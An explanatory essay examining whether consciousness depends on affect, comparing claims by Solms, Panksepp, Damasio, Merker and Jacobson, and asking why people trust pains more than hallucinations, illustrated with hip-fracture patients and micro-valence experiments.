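# Does consciousness depend on affect, and do feelings deserve more credence than hallucinations?

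## What are affect, consciousness and hallucination, and what is being claimed about them?

Affect means mental states that are pleasant or unpleasant, including pleasure, pain, hunger, moods and felt emotions. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how it relates to consciousness. Some hold that all conscious experience depends on affect, so a creature that could not feel good or bad could not consciously see or hear either. Others think such a creature could consciously see, hear and think. A related dispute is whether feelings deserve more credence than hallucinations. Most people treat a pain or a fear as beyond doubt but readily dismiss a hallucination or a mental image, and it is not obvious what justifies the difference.

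Both disputes come up with hospital patients in Lund, Sweden. Hommel, Kock and colleagues (2012), in *The Patient's View of Nursing Care after Hip Fracture*, interviewed ten people recovering from a broken hip. Several had hallucinated at night, which they put down to too much pain medicine. One saw a man standing so close that the patient reached out to him, felt only empty space, and concluded that he was a hallucination. The patients also described intense pain, worst when they moved, and nobody in the interviews concluded that the pain was not there. Hommel and colleagues do not record whether the patient who reached out was in pain at that moment, but pain and hallucinations can occur together. According to the review *Multisensory hallucinations and other unusual sensory experiences in the context of migraine*, hallucinations can come before, during or after a migraine headache.

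If the patient was in pain, and doubted the figure but not the pain, the puzzle about trust is whether that difference was justified. The puzzle about dependence is whether the patient would have had any experience of a man by the bed without ever having been able to feel pain, comfort or anything else good or bad.

### The vocabulary of feeling

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. Seeing a man by the bed is a conscious state, but the narrowing of one's pupils in bright light presumably is not. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers divides consciousness into sensory experience (seeing, hearing), affective experience (pleasure, sorrow) and the experience of thinking and acting. The dependence dispute is over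 whether the other kinds could exist without the affective kind.

Psychologists commonly describe affect along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and relaxation is low. Distress is also high in arousal, but it is unpleasant.

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps bodily variables within the limits of survival. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of human core temperature, which settles between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. A runner on a hot day may start to sweat before noticing anything. To sweat at the right time, the body has to sense its own internal condition, which is called interoception. Sensing a full bladder or a racing heart is interoception too. If the heat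 becomes oppressive, the runner now has a feeling, which is an affective state as the person consciously experiences it. If the runner becomes afraid of collapsing, that fear is an emotion, an affective episode about something in particular, usually with bodily changes and an urge to act.

A bodily need can exist without being felt. Solms and colleagues point out that a lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long lecture, but the lecturer feels the need to urinate only at the end, when relief becomes possible. Researchers who study animals often want a term that leaves open whether a state is felt. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses "affective state" for conditions that an animal may or may not experience, and "feeling" only for those it does experience.

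### Hallucinations, illusions and images

A hallucination is an experience like perception with no corresponding object present. In an illusion, the object is present but appears other than it is, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. The border between the two is not always sharp. Dolcini notes in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* that people see faces in curtains and clouds, and that particular things in view can trigger hallucinations. Some of the Lund patients saw "silent old men" on the curtain and on the chairs, and it is hard to know whether they were hallucinating men or misperceiving the curtain and chairs.

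Voluntary imagery also lacks a present object, but a person who pictures a friend's face knows that they are producing the image. Dolcini describes a family of theories on which many hallucinations begin as ordinary images or inner speech, and become hallucinatory when the person has no sense of having intended them and attributes them to something outside. If those theories are right, an image and a hallucination may differ less in what they look like than in whether the person has a sense of producing them.

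Hallucinations also vary in whether the person having them can tell them apart from perception. Some are indistinguishable from it, and *The unity of hallucinations* (Dorsch, 2010) gives the example of hearing the phone ring while in the shower. In other cases the experience itself seems unreal, and some people who hear voices can tell from how the voices strike them that nobody is speaking. Clinicians sometimes use the term "pseudo-hallucination" for any case in which the person knows that the thing is unreal, which is the definition in *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*. That definition does not quite match the first distinction, because a person can know that a hallucination is unreal without being able to tell from the experience itself. The Lund patient learned that the man was unreal by reaching for him, and nothing in the interview suggests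 that the man looked unreal.

Some people do not realize that they are hallucinating. In *Hydromorphone-Induced Tactile Hallucinations*, Kiyokawa and Haning (2021) report on a woman who saw beetles and flies crawling along her bed rails after taking hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller. She thought the hospital had an infestation and argued about it with a relative sitting beside her. An explanation of why people trust feelings more than hallucinations should therefore assume only that people tend to dismiss hallucinations, not that they always do.

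### Four claims about dependence

"Consciousness depends on affect" can mean several things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The universal-valence claim is that every conscious experience is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree, down to the sight of a grey wall. A research project called *Evaluating Consciousness* defends something close to this, namely that valence pervades the whole of perception. (Extending it to thoughts would be a further step.)

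The capacity claim is that a creature with no capacity for affect could not be conscious at all. It is a claim about creatures, not individual experiences. Anyone who accepts it must deny that philosophical Vulcans are possible. This is Chalmers's name for imagined beings that are conscious but have no capacity for affect.

The source claim is that the brain processes that generate affect make every other mental state conscious. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* states bluntly that "the experiencing subject is constituted by affect".

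The origin claim is that affect was the first form of consciousness to evolve, or the first to develop in an individual. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* calls affective consciousness "perhaps the most ancient variant" and gives pure pain as the example. *When does consciousness arise?* draws on work that treats feelings of the body's condition, such as hunger and thermal discomfort, as an early-emerging foundation for the rest of consciousness.

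None of the last three claims entails the universal-valence claim, though the inference is easy to make. A creature might need the capacity for affect in order to be conscious at all and still have conscious moments that feel neither good nor bad, just as a human needs the capacity to breathe in order to live unaided, yet a free diver can go minutes without a breath. Similarly, the processes that generate affect could make the sight of blue conscious without making it pleasant or unpleasant. The origin claim is about how consciousness began, and evolution can put old traits to new uses. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) illustrates this with feathers, which may have evolved first for warmth and only later served for flight. Even if they did, a feather on a modern wing need not be there to keep the bird warm.

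Solms and colleagues, prominent defenders of the source and origin claims, leave this gap open. They state both claims in a single sentence, holding that affect evolved first and that perceptual and cognitive consciousness physiologically require it. Later in the same paper, they do not decide whether the colour blue or the sound of middle C comes with any affect.

The origin claim does not entail the capacity claim either. Snakes descend from animals with legs, and a creature without affect might in principle descend from creatures that had it, while keeping their sight. The one inference among the four that holds is from the universal-valence claim, read as a claim about what is possible, to the capacity claim. If every possible conscious experience has valence, then a creature with no capacity for affect can have no conscious experience. Chalmers considers an opponent who argues this way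 that Vulcans are impossible, and he replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. If he is right, the opponent's argument fails, but the capacity claim could still be true for another reason, since people who have neutral experiences also have the capacity for affect.

### Sufficient and necessary

Even if affect suffices for consciousness, it doesn't follow that consciousness requires affect. Rain is enough to wet a pavement, but a pavement can also be wet because someone used a hose. Similarly, a creature in agony is conscious, but no number of examples of conscious suffering can show whether a creature with no capacity for agony or relief could be conscious.

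The two claims often appear together in the literature. Solms and colleagues quote Nagel's summary of Solms's view, that affect is "sufficient for consciousness" and that other mental functions, when they are conscious, are conscious because they serve affect. The first part is about sufficiency, while the second is close to the source claim and needs its own evidence.

Even sufficiency is less certain than the example of agony suggests. A *feeling* suffices for consciousness by definition, since it is an affective state that someone consciously experiences. Whether affect in the wider sense suffices depends on what valence is. Mikhalevich, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, sets out two accounts. On the first, valence is a felt quality, intrinsically good or bad, so it is always conscious. On the second, valence is a representation of value that helps an animal decide and learn,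 and an animal might have it without feeling anything.

Mikhalevich then writes that if valence and consciousness are constitutively related (for example, if being conscious is part of what valence is, and not merely an effect of it), the distribution of consciousness will exactly track the distribution of valence. That doesn't seem to follow. The felt-quality account implies that every creature with valence is conscious, but exact tracking also requires that every conscious creature has valence, which is the capacity claim again.

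### Three things to trust a feeling about

Credence is how confident a person is that something is true, whether or not the evidence warrants that confidence. How much credence a feeling deserves depends on what one takes it as evidence for. A person with hip pain might hold at least three beliefs based on the pain: that it is occurring, that it is of a certain kind and strength, and that something is wrong with the hip.

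One patient in the Lund interviews was sure of the first belief, that it hurt, but unsure of the second, about how bad the pain was. When staff asked for a rating on a scale, the patient thought the pain had probably been 4 or 5 at first, then perhaps 6, and remarked that rating it was not like reading a thermometer. The third belief can be plainly false, because pleasure can be real and still be a poor guide to what the body lacks. People often eat chocolate because it tastes good when their bodies have no shortage of sugar, and Solms and colleagues mention that cocaine produces pleasure while meeting no nutritional need.

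The same three questions apply to a hallucination, including whether it occurred. The Lund patient stopped believing that a man was there but never withdrew the report of having seen one.

People can apparently be wrong about what kind of experience they are having, even while they are having it. *Visual hallucinosis during hypoperfusion of the right occipito-temporal cortex* (Sanda, Escribano Paredes and Ferastraoaru, 2022) describes two women who hallucinated while part of the visual brain was short of blood. Both knew that the images were unreal but described them as completely natural. Clinicians then questioned them about the details while they were still hallucinating. One woman realised that the writing she saw on the wall was illegible. Both noticed that the people and plants drifted along an elliptical path with none of the movements of living things, and that the images blurred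 where they met the background. This is evidence from only two patients. The flaws may also have been there all along, or the questioning may have changed how the images looked, and Sanda and colleagues allow for both explanations. Only the first would involve an error of introspection, the process by which people judge their own current mental states.

A hallucination is wrong in what it indicates about the world. Dorsch observes that one can in principle always check this by trying to grasp the object or by asking other people whether they see it too. Bodily sensations can be checked in the same way. The woman who saw beetles later did have the sensation of bugs crawling on her forehead and in her hair, but a careful search of her bedclothes and a physical examination found no bugs.

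A fair comparison of pains and hallucinations has to ask the same question about both, but the everyday contrast usually asks a different question about each. "I am certainly in pain" is about whether an experience is occurring, while "there was no man", said of a hallucinated man, is about the world.

When the patient's hand met empty air, the patient stopped believing in the man but still believed they had had an experience of one. Similarly, an X-ray that shows no fracture counts against someone's belief that their hip is broken, but they will still believe that it hurts. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that nobody can hallucinate a pain, because the belief in the pain survives the X-ray. But that belief should be compared with the patient's belief in having had the experience, which also survived, and not with the belief in the man.

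## Why do some scientists think consciousness begins with feeling?

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst at the University of Cape Town, has argued in detail that consciousness begins with feeling. He and his colleagues also attribute this view to Jaak Panksepp, Antonio Damasio, Bjorn Merker, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Anil Seth, among others. Most of these researchers give the regulation of the body a central place in the mind, but they don't all think that affect makes sight or thought conscious.

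### Panksepp, Damasio and Merker

Panksepp (1943–2017) founded affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotion. According to Closer To Truth's *Panksepp’s Primal Affective Consciousness*, he identified seven such systems in mammals and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. They lie mostly below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and each originates in and around the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain region where emotional and pain circuits converge.

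Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation of the brain. Where a current makes an animal behave emotionally, the animal also learns to seek or avoid the current, as it would a reward or a punishment. People who receive comparable stimulation report feeling better or worse. Panksepp concluded that the animals feel something too.

Even if Panksepp was right about where affect comes from, his evidence would be just as strong if sight were conscious without affect. On dependence, he made the origin claim, that affective experience came first, both in evolution and in individual development, and later kinds of consciousness grew on top of it. Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, went further. They wrote that without constant feeling, conscious perceiving and thinking "would either not exist or would gradually decay". The first possibility is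 close to the source claim, but the second would allow perception to exist without affect for a while. They also wrote that low-level affects constantly accompany thinking and perceiving, which is close to the universal-valence claim.

The age of the emotional circuits doesn't show which kind of experience came first. The superior colliculus, which maps where things are around the animal, lies next to the PAG, and all vertebrates have some version of both. Solms and Panksepp suggest that sight at this level of the brain may feel like little more than affect and bodily orientation. That would preserve the claim that consciousness began with feeling, but it is hard to see how anyone could test their suggestion.

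Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that bacteria and plants sense and respond without experiencing anything, and that consciousness began when animals with nervous systems came to have homeostatic feelings. These include hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, and fainter feelings of warmth, breathing and heartbeat. The neurons that carry signals from inside the body have little or no insulation, and some lie where molecules in the blood can reach them directly. Damasio and Damasio think this close interaction between body and nerves produces feeling, and that the nervous system has no comparable interaction with the outside world.

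An animal that also forms images of its surroundings can combine them with its feelings, which gives it a perspective with itself as the subject. Damasio and Damasio therefore make the origin claim. They also call homeostatic feelings "essential" to consciousness in vertebrates, which amounts to the capacity claim for vertebrates only.

Their conclusion depends partly on their definition of consciousness as a principal means for an organism to experience what is going on inside its body. Anyone who accepts that definition will easily agree that consciousness began with bodily feelings. Someone who uses the word in Nagel's sense still needs a reason to think that no animal saw light consciously before any animal felt hungry. The exposed neurons might explain what is distinctive about bodily feelings, but they aren't a reason to think those feelings came first.

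The neuroscientist Merker is the least certain ally of this view. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argued that key mechanisms of consciousness lie in the upper brainstem, while the cortex elaborates what an animal is conscious of. His central idea is the selection triangle. As Closer To Truth's *Merker’s Midbrain-Centered Reality Space* explains it, an animal has to select a target, select an action that suits its posture and movement, and rank its motives. Letting these three constrain one another takes less effort than working out each separately. For example, a thirsty antelope may be heading for the nearest water when it notices a lion there. Safety now outranks thirst, so the antelope needs a new target, and its best move depends partly on which way it is already running.

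Motivation is one corner of this triangle, but Merker defined consciousness as the "medium" of any possible experience. By this definition, to see, hear or feel something is to be conscious, and feeling has no special status. He illustrated this with an Indian "scale of sentience" in which every stage counts as conscious. It begins with a bare "This" and reaches "I am affected by this" only at the third stage. So Merker supports Solms about the brainstem, but his definition doesn't commit him to any of the four claims about affect.

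Others have applied Merker's theory without giving affect much of a role. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes how Barron and Klein extended it to insects, because a region of the insect brain also models the moving animal in its environment. Collerton and Perry (2007) complained that Merker defines consciousness so broadly that it would be hard to find an organism with a brain that didn't qualify.

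### Competing needs

Solms's argument begins with homeostasis, in which reflexes meet most needs without feeling. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he says he doesn't believe thermostats are conscious. Homeostasis alone can't explain why people feel hungry or short of breath.

Complex animals can't act on all their needs at once. Nobody can eat and sleep at the same time, for example. The brain therefore has to rank its needs and change the ranking as circumstances change. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, a summary of his book, Solms (2021) borrows Merker's triangle and places this ranking mainly in the PAG. The animal feels the highest-ranked need and handles the others automatically. A person running from danger, he notes, may wet themselves without thinking about it.

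When reflexes fail, the prioritized need has to guide voluntary action. Solms's example is a burning building. Breathing normally adjusts itself, but in a room full of carbon dioxide it can't restore the balance of gases in the blood, and a person who has never been in this situation has no ready-made prediction about which way to go. But they can feel themselves suffocating. If the feeling eases as they move left, they can carry on, and if it gets worse, they can turn back. Feeling lets them find out how an untried action is going while there is still time to change it. Solms and colleagues contrast this with a population of animals that has no such feeling. Trapped in the same way, these animals would behave more or less at random, and only those that happened to go the right way would survive to pass on their genes.

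This explains why people rarely notice their breathing until something goes wrong with it. But the guidance in the example doesn't obviously require a feeling. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in a similar way, by comparing the concentration of a nutrient now with its level a few seconds ago. If the level is rising, it keeps swimming, and if not, it tumbles in a random new direction. Damasio and Damasio deny that bacteria experience anything, and Solms holds that only some living things are conscious. He can reply that the bacterium follows a fixed rule, whereas the person in the building has to weigh several needs in a situation that no rule covers. The argument then depends mostly on what is special about having several needs.

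### Why the needs don't add up

Solms and colleagues argue that different needs can't be added into a single total. Suppose a person in a fire is at 8/10 for overheating and 8/10 for suffocation, or 16/20 in total. Getting away from the flames could bring overheating down to zero and halve the total, but the person would still be at 8/10 for suffocation and might die of it. Solms also gives the example of someone who is moderately afraid (5/10) and very sleepy (9/10). Sleep would remove most of the total, but it would be a bad idea if a predator were nearby.

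The brain therefore has to treat needs as separate categories. Solms and colleagues compare them with weight and height, which differ in quality, whereas 70 kg and 90 kg differ only in quantity. They suggest that this separation may be the evolutionary basis of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Suffocating would feel different from overheating because an animal that confused the two would die.

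The argument for separate categories seems largely right, but the step to qualia uses "quality" to mean both a difference in kind and a way something feels. Weight and height differ in kind, yet a spreadsheet can store both without feeling anything. A car has separate gauges for fuel and engine temperature because a full tank can't make up for an overheating engine. This shows why a system might need a separate signal for each need, but not why the signals should feel like anything. At most, the argument explains why thirst and fear feel different in a creature that already has feelings.

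A single number could still guide the animal, even though simple addition fails. The animal could act on its worst need instead of the total. In the building, the worst need is 8/10 and stays at 8/10 after the person escapes the flames, so someone following this rule would keep looking for air. Solms and colleagues accept that an agent must eventually use one quantity to choose between actions, but they insist that it calculates this quantity from a model that keeps the needs distinct. A machine could do that whether or not it felt anything.

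### Precision and felt uncertainty

The mathematical part of the theory comes from Solms's work with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that persist by keeping themselves in the states they expect to be in. These expectations can be innate, such as a normal body temperature, or learned from experience. Some signals about the body and the world are unreliable, so the brain must estimate how far to trust each prediction and each signal. This estimate is called precision, and it is the inverse of variance.

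Suppose the brain predicts a core temperature of 37 °C with a precision of 4, and a reading arrives from the body of 39 °C with a precision of 1. A precision of 4 means a variance of 1/4, or a typical error of half a degree. A precision of 1 means a typical error of a whole degree. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

(4 × 37 + 1 × 39) ÷ (4 + 1) = 37.4 °C

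The estimate stays close to the prediction because the prediction has higher precision. If the precision of the reading rises to 4, the two count equally and the estimate becomes 38 °C. Only the confidence in the reading has changed, not the reading itself or the prediction.

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms gives free energy as:

F = ½ × (e · ω · e − log ω)

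Here e is the prediction error, the difference between the signal and the prediction, and ω (omega) is precision. The first term is the squared error multiplied by precision, so an error counts for more when the signal is trustworthy. Without the second term, the brain could reduce F to zero by giving every signal a precision of zero and ignoring all its errors. The logarithm prevents this by raising F as precision approaches zero. For an error of 2 degrees, F is 2 at a precision of 1, about 7.3 at a precision of 4, and about 1.2 at a precision of 1/4. The last value is the lowest possible for that error, because F is smallest when precision equals 1/e². A brain that keeps making errors of 2 degrees should therefore become less confident.

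There are three ways to reduce F. An overheated person can act, for example by moving into the shade. Their brain can revise its prediction to match the body's higher temperature, or it can adjust the precision. Solms identifies affect with the adjustment of precision. People feel better or worse as they become more or less confident that they are meeting their most pressing need, which is why he calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". In the burning building, a person whose air hunger eases would be feeling their growing confidence in the decision to go left.

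Uncertainty in this sense differs from ordinary doubt, since a castaway who is certain there is no fresh water will still be thirsty. Solms can partly explain this, because he holds that expectations about needs such as water are innate and that experience can't override them. The castaway's brain therefore keeps expecting a hydrated body and registering an error. But if unpleasantness is increasing uncertainty, it is less clear why a steady thirst should keep feeling bad.

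The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a different difficulty in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (NeuroBanter, 2021), his review of Solms's book. Researchers typically associate the adjustment of precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness. Someone listening for their name in a noisy waiting room may give more weight to sounds without feeling any better or worse. Navigation software can give less weight to a satellite signal in a tunnel, and presumably feels nothing. In Solms's own equations, precision controls perception and action as well as affect. Solms answers that signals about the body take priority, since an animal that ignored its oxygen supply would soon die. This is a good reason for suffocation to interrupt listening, but it doesn't show that listening is conscious only because of the body.

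Seth agrees with Solms that conscious experience is based on how the brain perceives and regulates the body, and praises him for saying so. But he finds it hard to accept that the source of consciousness lies in the brainstem.

Barrett's place on Solms's list is also complicated because her best-known view conflicts with Panksepp's. She argues that the brain constructs emotions such as fear from more general affect and learned concepts, while he thought that fear has its own inborn circuit. But their disagreement is about particular emotions, and someone on either side could think that affect is basic to consciousness.

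### Could feeling go on without experience?

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. Chalmers, who named it, asked why the brain's processing of light and sound doesn't go on "in the dark", with no inner feel. Solms thinks the question seems unanswerable only because Chalmers and others took vision as their example. People can react to things they don't consciously see, so an account of what vision does won't explain why seeing comes with experience. Solms argues that affect is different because you can't have a feeling without feeling it.

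Nobody can have a feeling without feeling it, but this is true by definition, just as nobody can have a conscious sight without consciously seeing it. A fair comparison with unconscious vision would ask whether a brain could rank its needs, adjust its precision and steer the body out of a burning building without any feeling. Solms insists that his point is not merely semantic, and he supports it with evidence that damage to the brainstem's arousal system abolishes consciousness. That evidence may show which part of the brain people need in order to feel, but it doesn't show that this part's job couldn't be done without feeling.

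Solms concedes that a non-conscious mechanism could conceivably have done the same job. He compares consciousness with legs. Some animals get around without legs, but humans have them, and biologists don't have to prove that legs were the only option. This comparison answers the question of why evolution didn't use a different mechanism. But Chalmers asks whether exactly the same mechanism could run without experience. Legs raise no similar puzzle, because once the bones, muscles and nerves work as they do in a walking person, nothing more is needed for walking.

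Solms and colleagues try to close this gap with three features of affect that, they say, together make a feeling. Affect is subjective, in that a lack of oxygen is bad for the person in the building but not for the universe. It comes in different qualities, and it is selective, because only the most pressing needs are felt. In the same limited sense, a drought is bad for an oak but not for the universe. The oak also has distinct needs, since extra light can't make up for missing water. Damasio and Damasio deny that plants have experiences. If they are right, a living thing can have its own interests and several distinct needs without feeling anything. Solms then has to show that selecting among those needs produces feeling.

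Solms has a better argument, based on a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher John Locke. In it, one person's experiences of red and green are swapped relative to another's, so that ripe tomatoes look to one as grass looks to the other. Both people call tomatoes "red" and stop at red lights, so the swap makes no difference to their behaviour. But swapping pleasure and pain surely would, as Solms and colleagues point out, because someone who enjoyed burns and hated eating would not live long.

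This does suggest a closer link between how a feeling feels and what it does than between how a colour looks and what it does. It's hard to make sense of a person who finds agony delightful but screams and pulls away just like everyone else. Still, Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it can be like. Because the comparison swaps one conscious feeling for another, it leaves open whether a creature could avoid fire and seek food without feeling pleasure or pain.

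Nagel is the most eminent philosopher to take Solms's side, though his support is limited. Solms and colleagues quote a 2023 lecture in which he called affect "the most promising place to start" in looking for a theory on which mind and body are one thing. They also report that in 2021 he accepted that an "affective zombie", presumably a being with all the workings of affect but no feeling, is logically impossible. If he is right, a sufficiently complete copy of the mechanism could not run without feeling.

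But Nagel doesn't think Solms has explained why. Solms holds that brain activity and experience are two appearances of a single underlying process, as lightning and thunder are of an electrical discharge. According to Closer To Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, Nagel replied that the analogy fails because an experience isn't a perception of something beyond itself. Someone who hears thunder is hearing the effect of a discharge somewhere else, but someone in pain isn't perceiving something separate from the pain. Nagel also argued that a description abstract enough to cover both brain and experience leaves out the subjective character that needs explaining, and that no correspondence between the two shows why a system organised in this way must have a point of view. These objections are consistent with his denial of affective zombies, because a person can be convinced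 that two things can't exist separately without knowing why.

### Is affect just one content among others?

Even a complete explanation of feeling would not explain why sight should depend on it. Solms argues that there can be no objects of consciousness without a subject, someone to whom the objects appear, and that affect constitutes the subject. In his view, perceptions become conscious when they bear on a felt need, which he sums up as "I feel like this about that". In the burning building, the person would consciously see the exit because it matters to someone who is suffocating. When nothing is urgent, SEEKING takes over, and the person feels at least some interest in the world.

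Experiences plausibly need a subject, but it is much less obvious that the subject has to consist of affect. Merker's theory suggests an alternative, in which the subject is the moving animal at the centre of its surroundings. Such an animal would have a point of view and would have to rank its motives, but the ranking might not feel good or bad.

Solms and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from perception. If a vertical line moves exactly with the eyes, so that its image stays on the same part of the retina, it soon fades from view. They infer that we stop being conscious of things that are perfectly predictable, and that perception and affect both involve felt uncertainty. A more ordinary explanation is that cells in the visual system respond strongly to change and adapt to a constant image. Even if uncertainty about the line keeps it visible, that uncertainty need not feel pleasant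 or unpleasant.

The two best-known rival theories give affect no special role. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems for memory, planning and speech. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work together as a whole. Both theories imply that a pain is conscious for the same reason a sound is, and both allow for a creature that is conscious only of sounds. Solms disagrees with both because he thinks even highly integrated processing is unconscious unless it belongs to a system that has to act on its own needs.

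These theories place human consciousness in the cerebral hemispheres. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, researchers more commonly regard the upper brainstem as an "enabling condition", something that must work for consciousness to occur elsewhere. Closer To Truth compares it to a television's power supply. Solms objects that a power supply wouldn't affect what is on the screen, whereas drugs that act on the brainstem's arousal systems change people's moods. This is some evidence that the brainstem contributes affect. Workspace theorists could accept that and still hold that affect is one kind of content and plays no part in making colours or sounds conscious.

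The two sides may be able to partly combine their theories. Closer To Truth reports that the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache has proposed adopting some of Solms's concepts, and Solms describes a workspace that holds perceptions in mind while a person deals with a felt need. They would still have to settle whether a perception can enter the workspace and become conscious when the person feels no need at all. Solms's theory extends most naturally from feelings to unpleasant sensations, such as pain and disgust. He and his colleagues admit that the further step, to any sensations without affect, is "by no means obvious".

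## Can there be experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant?

Looking at a pen on a desk doesn't usually seem to feel good or bad. The universal-valence claim implies that it does feel at least slightly good or bad. If every possible experience does, the capacity claim is also true.

Hilla Jacobson, the philosopher behind *Evaluating Consciousness*, calls consciousness "by its very nature, affective". In *On the Very Idea of Valenced Perception*, Jacobson (2023) starts from pain, which she treats as a kind of perception because it carries information about where in the body something is wrong. A jogger who cracks her knee may be frightened, and annoyed about the runs she will miss, but those are reactions to the pain, whereas the hurting seems to be part of it. Jacobson argues that drinking pure vinegar or smelling a pungent durian is similar. Both can feel worse than many pains and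 give a person an immediate reason to get away. If the unpleasantness is part of the pain, it's hard to see why it wouldn't also be part of the taste or smell.

Sight is a harder case. Jacobson borrows an example from the philosopher Matthew Fulkerson, in which a woman with a severe fear of spiders opens a box and finds a tarantula. She would have felt the same fear if someone had told her about it, so the fear isn't specific to seeing. But Fulkerson thinks the spider also *looks* unpleasant to her. This is plausible for tarantulas but much less so for everyday objects like coffee mugs and chairs. Jacobson accepts that seeing most everyday objects appears neutral, so she relies on experiments for these cases.

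### Liking one mug more than another

Lebrecht, Bar and colleagues (2012), in *Micro-valences*, propose that most everyday objects have a slight valence, or "micro-valence", which people perceive as automatically as shape or colour. They imagine someone reaching for a mug when the phone rings and grabbing one seemingly at random. In their view, a micro-valence guides the choice. It comes partly from an object's appearance, since people tend to prefer curved objects to jagged ones even when the objects are unfamiliar. It also comes from past experience, as when people rated bedroom telephones as more pleasant than office telephones.

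Researchers have measured micro-valence by showing people pictures of objects and asking them to choose which they would most like to keep, or to rank them from unpleasant to pleasant. Jacobson reports that the two measures correlate strongly. The ratings are also consistent within and between people, so they aren't just noise around a neutral average. Other evidence suggests that valence enters early in perception. How quickly people judge whether two objects are the same depends partly on whether the objects' valences match. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict what an object is, registers valence within 80 to 130 milliseconds, before the visual regions that recognise the object in more detail do.

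These findings make it likely that the brain evaluates ordinary objects quickly and without instruction, but they are weaker evidence that people feel the evaluation. A participant who has to choose a mug may consistently choose blue ones without finding any of the mugs pleasant to look at. The timing doesn't show that the evaluation is felt either, because the brain does a great deal in 130 milliseconds that nobody experiences. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes a view on which low-level affect makes some things more noticeable, or gives them more weight in a decision, without changing the emotional side of conscious experience.

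The same doubt applies to an experiment by Panichello, Kveraga and colleagues (2017), reported in *Internal valence modulates the speed of object recognition*. They put people in a pleasant or unpleasant state, recorded their brain activity while they recognised objects, and found that the state influenced how quickly they did so. But something can influence the speed of recognition without being part of how the objects look, as coffee might.

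Mentec, Ivanchei and Cleeremans (2026) tested the universal-valence claim more directly in *Exploring the Role of Micro-Valence in Conscious Perception*. They reason that if valence is part of what it is like to see an object, it should affect which objects seem alike. They collected judgments from 149 people about 120 pictures of everyday objects. In one study people picked the odd one out, and in another they placed similar pictures closer together. To measure valence, the researchers had people choose objects to keep or give away as birthday presents. They also ran the pictures through artificial neural networks trained to classify objects, to see whether visual features alone could explain the results.

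Valence was related to similarity, and the features that the networks captured didn't entirely account for this. Mentec, Payet and colleagues (2026) found the relationship even when people had to answer under time pressure. Still, a balloon and a cake might seem alike because both belong at parties, which people also like, and a network that has learned only to classify pictures wouldn't necessarily capture that. Nor can a correlation across 120 pictures show that every experience has valence, as the universal-valence claim holds, because it could arise even if a third of the objects left everyone completely indifferent. Even Lebrecht and colleagues, who write that micro-valence is "always present", allow that some objects may be truly neutral.

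### Valence and brightness

The experiments leave open what it would mean for valence to be part of a perception and not just a reaction to it. Someone who used to hate aubergine may come to love it, although it still seems to taste the same. If the same taste can be delicious or disgusting, the deliciousness seems to be a reaction to the taste and not part of it.

Jacobson answers with an analogy to colour. Every shade has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. A red can be darker or lighter while its hue and saturation stay the same, but we don't think of brightness as something added to a finished shade, because every red must have some brightness. She suggests that valence is likewise a dimension of perceptual experience. The taste of aubergine can vary from disgusting to delicious while its sensory qualities stay the same, and where it falls on that dimension is part of what the experience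 is like.

The analogy also fits a peculiarity of pleasure and pain. A red circle and a red rectangle can share the same red, but a dark red and a dark blue may be equally dark without sharing a separate look of darkness. Jacobson thinks the same is true of a migraine and a burn, which may be equally unpleasant even though nobody can pick out one feeling of unpleasantness that occurs in both.

She mentions a way to test how closely the two aspects are bound together. With some pairs of features, random changes in one make people slower and less accurate at judging the other. Psychologists call this Garner interference, and Mentec, Malaise and Cleeremans (2025) have studied it between valence and hue. Interference would give Jacobson's model some support, though people might process the two features together without feeling them together.

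### Zero, or nothing to measure

Suppose an apple tastes not even slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Jacobson tentatively says that this experience has a valence of zero, the midpoint between negative and positive, rather than no valence. On this view, all perceptual experience has a valence.

Barlassina, in *Valence*, holds instead that seeing a pen has no valence at all, just as someone without a bank account has no balance. On his theory, an experience is pleasant if it contains a command to have more of itself, and unpleasant if it contains a command to have less. Seeing the pen contains information about where the pen is, but no such command.

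The first of these views changes what Jacobson is claiming. An experience at zero is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so a single one would refute the universal-valence claim and leave only the weaker idea that every experience has a place on the scale.

That weaker idea doesn't rule out a creature without affect. Every frame of a black-and-white film has a colour saturation of zero, and the film can't record any other value. Similarly, a creature might see and hear with a valence of zero throughout its life because its brain could produce no other value. Jacobson could reply that a creature whose valence can't vary isn't on the scale at all. But then a neutral experience would have a valence of zero only if the creature could also feel good or bad, and she would need a separate argument that every conscious creature can feel good or bad.

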